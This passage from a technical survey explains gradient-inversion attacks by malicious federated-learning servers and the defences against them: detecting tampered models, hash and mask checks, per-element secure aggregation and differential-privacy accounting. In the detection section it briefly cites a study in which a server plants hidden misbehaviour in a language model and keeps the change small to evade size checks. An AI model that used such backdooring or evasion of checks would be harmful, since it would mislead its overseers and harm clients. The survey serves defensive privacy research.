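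Layer normalisation helps conceal the attack by cancelling the altered adapter's output, so the model works as well as before. In tests on four language models and four datasets, the server recovered 59% to 79% of the fine-tuning texts with their meaning largely intact. The attack needs public text resembling the clients' data and a federation that uses this type of adapter at the embedding layer.

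### Can clients detect an altered model?

Added layers are the easiest change to spot. Clients normally agree on the architecture beforehand, and standard software raises an error or ignores the extra weights if a model doesn't match. Gong and colleagues gave this as their reason for altering only weights in ARES. The check is useless if the server's operator designed the architecture with the attack in mind. Models for text and tables often already begin with a fully connected layer. The server can also train a model normally for many rounds before switching to malicious weights.

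Altered weights often have telltale patterns, such as identical rows or filters that copy the image unchanged. Fowl and colleagues point out that a server can disguise these patterns by shuffling the neurons and adding random ones. Gradient checks can also miss the alterations. One published score measures whether a single example dominates the batch's gradient, but Wang and Li found that the score stayed near zero for the *Robbing the Fed* layer, which captures many examples at once.

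Their own detector trains the received model for five steps on 128 examples and flags sudden jumps in the weights' statistics. The check took less than a second on a powerful desktop computer. Against one attack on a ResNet-18, the largest jump scored about 10¹¹, while an unaltered model stayed below 4,000 throughout training. Other signs of the same attack scored only about 2,000, so a subtler attack could go undetected.

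Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested four attacks that their inventors considered stealthy, including SEER. They found that clients could detect the attacks effectively by looking for improbable weight structures and unusual behaviour of the loss and gradients. This is the best evidence so far that clients can protect themselves, and it weakens the warning about hidden changes that the group gave in an earlier survey. The method assumes that clients keep the model they trained in their previous round, so a phone that takes part only once has no earlier model to compare with.

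None of this proves that the checks would stop a server that knows about them. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) concerns a different attack, in which the server plants hidden misbehaviour in a language model, but it illustrates the problem. The malicious change was two to three times larger than the usual change between rounds, so a size check could catch it, but a server that knows about the check can keep its change small.

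### Making sure that everyone has the same model

Clients can prevent model inconsistency without judging whether a model looks suspicious. Each client signs a hash (a short fingerprint) of the model it received and sends it to the others through the server. If the hashes differ, the clients stop. This requires an extra exchange of messages unless the clients combine it with the protocol's setup, and it needs the same trusted registry of identities as secure aggregation.

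In *NOMAI* (2026), committees of participants make a similar check before any computation begins. They multiply the differences between their models by random public numbers, add the results, and abort unless the total is zero.

Pasquini and colleagues suggest a method with less overhead, which makes the masks depend on the model and needs no additional messages. Clients i and j normally expand their shared seed $s_{ij}$ into a mask. In this method, each instead feeds the seed and its own model into a pseudorandom function F, so client i adds $F(s_{ij}, \theta_i)$ and client j subtracts $F(s_{ij}, \theta_j)$. These cancel only if the models are the same. If client 1 adds 62 and client 2, with a different model, subtracts 17, a random error of 45 remains in the sum, so the server learns nothing useful.

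Neither method stops the server from sending the same altered model to every client, as *Robbing the Fed* does and LOKI can. They also don't suit federations where clients legitimately hold different models, for instance because slow devices start from an older version or less powerful ones train a smaller network.

Clients can also check the server's arithmetic. Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*, present a protocol that lets clients verify the sum of their updates without seeing each other's. Pasquini and colleagues note that this check is meaningful only if clients then compute the new model themselves. Even then, it doesn't protect against a first model that the server designed for an attack.

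### Revealing only coordinates with enough contributors

Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues (2025), in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, change what the server may unmask. Many of these attacks leave a single client with a non-zero value at some coordinate, the same exposure that occurs in sparse updates. Their protocol reveals the sum at a coordinate only if at least t honest clients contributed a non-zero value there:

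1. Each client adds extra masks to its non-zero entries only, and tells the server where those entries are.
2. The server passes the positions to a committee, which shares the extra masks with the clients.
3. For each coordinate with enough contributors, the committee returns the total of the contributors' masks. It withholds the rest.

The server gains nothing by misreporting the positions. If only client 1 contributed but the server also names clients 2 and 3, the committee returns the total of three masks. The sum contains only client 1's mask, so subtracting the total leaves random numbers. To allow for clients who collude with the server, the committee raises its threshold by the largest number of colluders it expects.

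In a simulation with 256 clients and five million weights, where the extra masks covered a tenth of the weights, the protocol added 1.6 seconds of computing per round for each client and 6 seconds for the server. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most one percentage point when the clients had similar data. When each client had only two of the ten digits and t was 20 or 30, accuracy fell by up to five points, because fewer clients contributed to the same weights.

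The protocol blocks the dead-model attack and LOKI, which rely on coordinates with only one contributor. Suimon and colleagues also list *Robbing the Fed* among the attacks it could prevent, but the FedSGD version of that attack doesn't need such coordinates. Suppose two neurons have neighbouring brightness thresholds, 40 clients each have one image above the first, and 39 of those images are also above the second. Both counts exceed t = 30, so the committee unmasks both neurons' gradients, and the difference between them isolates the remaining image. Clients set small entries to zero before sending, which may blur the result, but requiring t contributors doesn't itself stop the attack. Suimon and colleagues measured overhead and accuracy but didn't run any attacks.

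The canary gradient attack may even become easier. The server needs to know only whether the target client's entry is non-zero, and each client now sends it a list of non-zero positions. The server can check the target's list without giving the other clients a different model, as long as the entry is large enough that the client doesn't set it to zero. Suimon and colleagues leave protection against this kind of inference to future work.

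## Adding noise for a differential privacy guarantee

Fixed groups, matching hashes and minimum numbers of contributors each stop particular attacks, but a server can try others. Differential privacy limits every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. It requires a cap on how much one client can change the result and random noise in proportion to that cap. The noise makes the model less accurate, so most research in this area tries to get the same guarantee with less noise.

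### Clipping and the Gaussian mechanism

Each client first clips its update to a chosen length C:

$$\mathrm{clip}(x_i) = x_i \cdot \min\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert x_i\rVert}\Big).$$

With C = 1, an update of length 5 shrinks to length 1 but keeps its direction, and an update of length 0.5 stays the same. A small C distorts large updates, but a large C requires more noise.

After clipping, adding or removing one client moves the sum by at most C. The Gaussian mechanism then adds an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every entry of the sum. An attacker who wants to know whether a client took part has to tell apart two bell curves whose centres are at most C apart, so the signal-to-noise ratio is at most

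$$s = \frac{C}{\sigma} .$$

If the attacker is instead trying to tell which of two updates a client sent, the centres can be 2C apart, which doubles s. Published guarantees use both conventions, so two guarantees with the same figures may not give the same protection.

This limit holds against an attacker who knows every other client's update, has the exact candidate and has unlimited computing power. Gradient inversion works from the same noisy sum, so it can't do better than the best test on that sum. A similarity score gives no such limit, because it measures the result of only one attack on one message.

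The ratio s converts exactly into ε and δ. With Φ(z) for the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, the smallest valid δ for each ε is

$$\delta = \Phi\Big(\frac{s}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{s}\Big) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\Big(-\frac{s}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{s}\Big).$$

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) proves that no smaller δ works. The first three columns below follow tables in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026), where μ is the quantity called s here.

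| s | ε at δ = 0.00001 | Most clients detected at 1% false alarms | Rounds at s = 0.1 that add up to this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 1.3% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.4% | 25 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 9.2% | 100 |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 20% | 225 |
| 2 | 10 | 37% | 400 |

### Adding up over rounds

The last column shows how the guarantee weakens when a client takes part repeatedly. An attacker can combine evidence from T rounds, and with fresh noise in each round the total ratio is $s\sqrt{T}$. If the rounds have different ratios, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. The rule still holds when the server chooses each model after seeing earlier results.

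Adding up the ε values of the rounds gives a much higher total than calculating ε through s. A hundred rounds at s = 0.1 have an ε of 0.34 each, which add up to 34 with a δ of 0.001. For the same noise, the calculation through s gives an ε of 4.4 with a δ of 0.00001. Keeping the total s at 1 over 1,000 rounds requires s = 0.032 in each round, which means noise with a standard deviation of about 32C.

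A client's total privacy loss grows only in the rounds it takes part in, so a large population helps by letting each client take part less often. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes how Google reached ε = 0.994 for the Brazilian Portuguese model of its Gboard keyboard. More than 12,000 phones took part in each of 2,000 rounds, and no phone took part more than twice.

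Google's newer system, which collects encrypted training data before training starts, can spread each phone's contributions more evenly. Daly and colleagues (2026) compare the two systems over 5,000 rounds of 6,500 contributions. A phone could contribute up to eight times in the old system and three times in the new one. For the same guarantee, the old system would have needed noise of 9.54 times the clipping length, and the new one needs 5.16 times. Both systems correlate the noise between rounds so that much of it cancels in the trained model, which is why the simple square-root rule doesn't give their totals.

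The guarantee would be stronger still if the server did not know who took part, but the server normally picks the participants. Even in the new system, the operator can see which encrypted uploads each round uses. Daly and colleagues expect that hiding this would tighten the provable guarantee without extra noise.

### Who adds the noise

Noise that the server adds doesn't protect clients from the server, because even under secure aggregation the server sees the exact sum before adding the noise. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a system that combines secure aggregation with server-added noise.

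Clients can protect themselves from the server in two ways. Each can add enough noise to hide its own update, which gives local differential privacy. Alternatively, each can add a small share, so that the shares add up to enough noise once secure aggregation has hidden the individual messages. Independent noise adds up by its variance, so N clients who each add noise with standard deviation σ produce a sum with noise of σ√N. Suppose 1,000 clients clip to C = 1 and want s = 1:

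| Who adds the noise | Noise from each client | Noise in the sum | s for one unmasked message | s for one client in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client, for its own protection | 1 | 32 | 1 | 0.03 |
| All clients, in shares | 0.032 | 1 | 32 | 1 |

The noise in the sum is about 32 times larger with local noise than when each client adds only a share. A federation with local noise would need a million clients to get an average as accurate as 1,000 clients get by adding shares. But if secure aggregation fails, a client who added only a share has almost no protection, because s = 32 makes a candidate update trivial to confirm.

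In *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting*, McMillan, Javidbakht and colleagues (2022) at Apple propose a compromise for collecting usage statistics, such as how often people type new words. Each phone adds enough noise for a local guarantee and also sends its report through an aggregation protocol. When more than 1,000 people take part, a local ε of 3 becomes an ε of at most 1, with δ = 10⁻⁶. The phone specifies a minimum number of participants, and the protocol releases no sum if fewer take part.

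Noise added by clients also limits what a malicious server can gain by altering the model. Each client clips its update after training and then adds noise, so a trap layer can't make the clipped update longer than C. If the server sends every client except the target a model that produces zero gradients, the sum still includes the other clients' noise shares.

### Noise made of whole numbers

Secure aggregation works with whole numbers that wrap around at a limit, so the noise must be whole numbers too. Computers also can't represent ordinary Gaussian noise exactly, and the resulting errors can break the privacy guarantee.

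Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, draw the noise from a version of the bell curve that lives on the whole numbers. Each client:

1. Clips its update and divides it by a grid step, so that nearby whole numbers can represent each entry.
2. Applies a rotation that all clients and the server know, which spreads large entries over many coordinates and makes wrap-around errors rare.
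3. Rounds each entry at random to a neighbouring whole number. For example, 42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30% and 42 otherwise, so the rounding is right on average.
4. Adds its share of the discrete noise and sends the result, modulo the limit, to secure aggregation.

The server undoes the rotation and scaling on the sum. Rounding can lengthen an update by up to √d grid steps, and a longer update needs more noise, so clients repeat step 3 until the length is acceptable.

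The sum of the clients' discrete bell-curve noise does not exactly follow a discrete bell curve, so the bound on s includes an extra term, which is larger when the grid is coarser. With 1,000 clients and a million weights, this term is about 0.6 if each client's noise has a standard deviation of one grid step, and almost zero if the standard deviation is two steps. In experiments, using 16 bits per entry gave nearly the same accuracy as having a trusted server add ordinary noise.

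*The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu, 2021) avoids this problem by using Skellam noise, the difference between two Poisson random numbers. Sums of Skellam noise are also Skellam noise, and standard software already includes Poisson generators. The privacy guarantee is slightly weaker than with Gaussian noise of the same variance, but the gap shrinks toward zero as the variance grows.

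### Clients who withhold their noise

When each client adds a share of the noise, a client is protected only if the others add theirs. The proof by Kairouz and colleagues therefore counts only noise from trustworthy clients. Noise from a colluding client gives no protection if the client tells the server the values, because the server can subtract them.

In the example with 1,000 clients, s rises from 1 to 1.4 if half of them withhold their noise, and to 3.2 if 90% do. If every client except the victim is a fake created by the server, s is 32. Hartmann and Kairouz (2023) acknowledge in *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* that a malicious server could bypass the guarantee by using enough fake clients or by manipulating the key exchange.

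Each client's share of the noise can instead be made large enough for the smallest number of honest clients that the system accepts. The earlier secure aggregation example, with 100 clients and a threshold of 67, ensures at least 34 honest contributions, so each client would add noise as if only 34 clients were adding it. If all 100 turn out to be honest, the sum has 1.7 times as much noise as it needed. The calculation also has to allow for clients who drop out, because their noise is missing from the sum.

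### Protecting a record or a client

The same noise can give very different guarantees, depending on what clients clip. Clipping the whole update gives a guarantee that covers all of a client's data, while clipping each example's gradient before summing gives one that covers a single example. Zhang and colleagues, who showed that sums rarely give differential privacy without added noise, aimed for the weaker, record-level guarantee.

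A record-level guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of records a client has. If ε is 0.1 for one record, it can reach 10 for a client with 100. *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, by a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted, gives a fictional hospital example in which one system has an ε of 2 for a single diagnosis, 7 for a hospital visit and 21 for any patient. Three quarters of the patients have only one visit, so the ε of 7 applies to them.

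Client-level protection is usually impractical with a handful of hospitals. The sum of five clipped updates has a length of at most 5C, while the noise for s = 1 in a model with a million weights has a length of about 1,000C. If each hospital instead clips the gradient of each of its 10,000 patients, the sum can be as long as 50,000C, and the noise becomes tolerable. The server may still learn facts about a hospital as a whole, such as which scanner it uses or how common a disease is among its patients.

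### The values that deployed systems state

Company figures differ in what they protect and from whom. Most of the values below come from Ted's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* or from Google's own accounts:

| System | Stated guarantee | What it protects | Who can't get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard next-word models, 2024 | ε from 0.994 to 13.69, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | One user's contributions to a model | People who see the model |
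| Gboard English model, 2026 | ρ = 0.215 | One user's contributions to a model | Google too, if the secure hardware holds |
| Android text selection, 2023 | ε "in the hundreds" | Not stated precisely | An honest-but-curious server |
| Gboard search for new words | Local ε = 10, or 0.32 after aggregation | One word, of up to 60 in 60 days | The server |
| Apple word suggestions | Local ε = 16 | One user's reports for one day | The server |

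The limit for one person over a long period is much weaker than the limits in the last two rows, because each additional word or day adds to the total.

Daly and colleagues tested the 2026 English model on 3.5 million phones per group. Typing speed and the share of words that people corrected were no worse than with the production model. The production model's ρ was 0.641 on the same accounting. For Gaussian noise, the two models' ρ values correspond to s = 0.66 for the new model and 1.13 for the old one. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an attacker could detect at most 4.8% of users from the new model and 12% from the old. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

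Xu and Zhang report that practitioners consider an ε of about 10 reasonable for machine learning and an ε of 1 strong. The reported ε also depends on δ. Ted's list uses δ = 10⁻⁵, which gives a range of 0.69 to 10.61 for the Gboard models.

*Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that industry uses a wider range of ε values than academic research does and discloses too little about its settings. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) announced a public register of differential privacy deployments. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has proposed to host the register.

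### Reconstruction from noisy updates

In tests, enough noise consistently stops reconstruction, but findings differ on how much is enough because newer attacks tolerate more. *Differential Privacy* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2025) compared two defences on image models. DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise, greatly reduced reconstruction but moderately lowered accuracy. PDP-SGD, which replaces the noise with an extra penalty in the loss function, preserved accuracy but failed to stop the attack. A penalty changes the gradient without making it random, so a server with access to the penalty can include it in its calculations.

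*Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The attack recovered better images from noisy gradients than earlier attacks did, without knowing what kind of pictures the client had. Kalikman and colleagues' text attack, described earlier, still worked under noise that reduced an older attack's score to zero. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) includes differential privacy noise among its test conditions. Bouros and Liavas also found that an attacker who moderately overestimates the batch size usually does no worse.

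*Breaking the Privacy Promise* tested noise with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.1 per entry, together with clipping to length 4. Reconstruction survived the weaker noise but deteriorated noticeably under the stronger noise. The combined test clipped the gradient after adding the noise, which gives no formal guarantee because nothing limits the gradient's length before the noise is added. Even if clipping came first, noise of 0.1 on an update of length 4 would give s = 40, or an ε of about 970. An attacker who had the right candidate could confirm it without error, even though the reconstructed pictures were poor.

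### Are the guarantees too pessimistic?

Results like this support a common objection that if noise with an ε of 970 stops reconstruction, an ε of 1 requires far more noise than real attacks justify. Ted reports that differential privacy protects surprisingly well in practice even when ε is large, and that researchers don't fully understand why.

Part of the explanation follows from the guarantee itself. Suppose the client's secret is equally likely to be any of m candidates, and the attacker knows everything else. Without the client's message, a guess is right with probability 1/m. The same inequality that limits membership inference then limits the chance of picking the right candidate:

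$$P(\text{correct}) \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1/m) + s\big).$$

The attacker's guess works as a membership test for each of the m candidates. The tests' false-alarm rates add up to at most 1, so they average at most 1/m.

| s | ε at δ = 0.00001 | 10 candidates | 1,000 candidates | A million candidates | 10³⁰ candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 39% | 1.8% | 0.009% | practically 0 |
| 4 | 24 | 99.7% | 82% | 23% | practically 0 |
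| 10 | 92 | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% | 7% |

Reconstructing a photo means picking from far more possibilities than membership inference does. Elkordy and colleagues estimated that a CIFAR-10 photo holds 1,403 bits. If the attacker starts with that much uncertainty, spread evenly over the possible photos, even s = 40 leaves a chance of at most one in 30,000 of recovering the photo exactly. Weak noise can therefore provably make exact reconstruction very unlikely while giving little protection against membership inference.

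This protection weakens when an attacker has fewer possibilities to distinguish. An attacker may need only a recognisable likeness, or may already know most of a patient's record and have only ten possibilities left. The protection also disappears quickly when the same data is used repeatedly. If the same photo contributes to four rounds at s = 40, the total is 80, and the bound no longer excludes anything. A federation that relies on weak noise has to be sure that its secrets are large, that attackers know little about them and that clients rarely return.

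Reporting a privacy guarantee as a single pair of ε and δ can make it look weaker than it is. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, re-examined the guarantee for the 2020 US census. Its published ε of 19.61 permits almost perfect detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. The original guarantee, before its conversion to ε, allows a detection rate of at most about 70%, the same as an ε of 4.25 with δ = 0. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) argues for publishing the Gaussian DP parameter μ instead. Better reporting gives a tighter bound for the same noise, but a 70% detection rate is still weak protection.

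Ted replies that a method with a large but finite ε is still better than one with no proof. If an attack succeeds, the operator can add noise until the guarantee becomes meaningful again, whereas a broken heuristic may need a new design. This is a good reason to prefer calibrated noise, but an ε of several hundred is still not a strong guarantee.

### What an audit can add

An audit approaches the true ε from below. The auditor plants artificial records or updates in some training runs and leaves them out of others, attacks the results, and counts the errors. A detection rate TPR and a false-alarm rate FPR imply

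$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR} - \delta}{\mathrm{FPR}} .$$

If an attack detects 30% of the planted records with 1% false alarms, the true ε is at least 3.4, so a claimed ε of 2 must be wrong. Audits are therefore a good way to find errors in proofs and software, such as code that omits the noise.

The number of trials limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can prove. After 1,000 trials without a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.3%, so even a perfect attack proves only that ε is above roughly 5.8. The same limit capped the result of Ngo and colleagues' audit of sums without added noise.

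An audit also has to use the same information a real attacker would have. Hartmann and Kairouz tested Google's text-selection models with Secret Sharer, a method that plants unusual phrases in the training data and measures how much the finished model has memorised them. Even small amounts of noise more than halved this memorisation. But the formal guarantee limits what a server can learn from the noisy sum it receives in every round, and a test of the finished model doesn't measure that.
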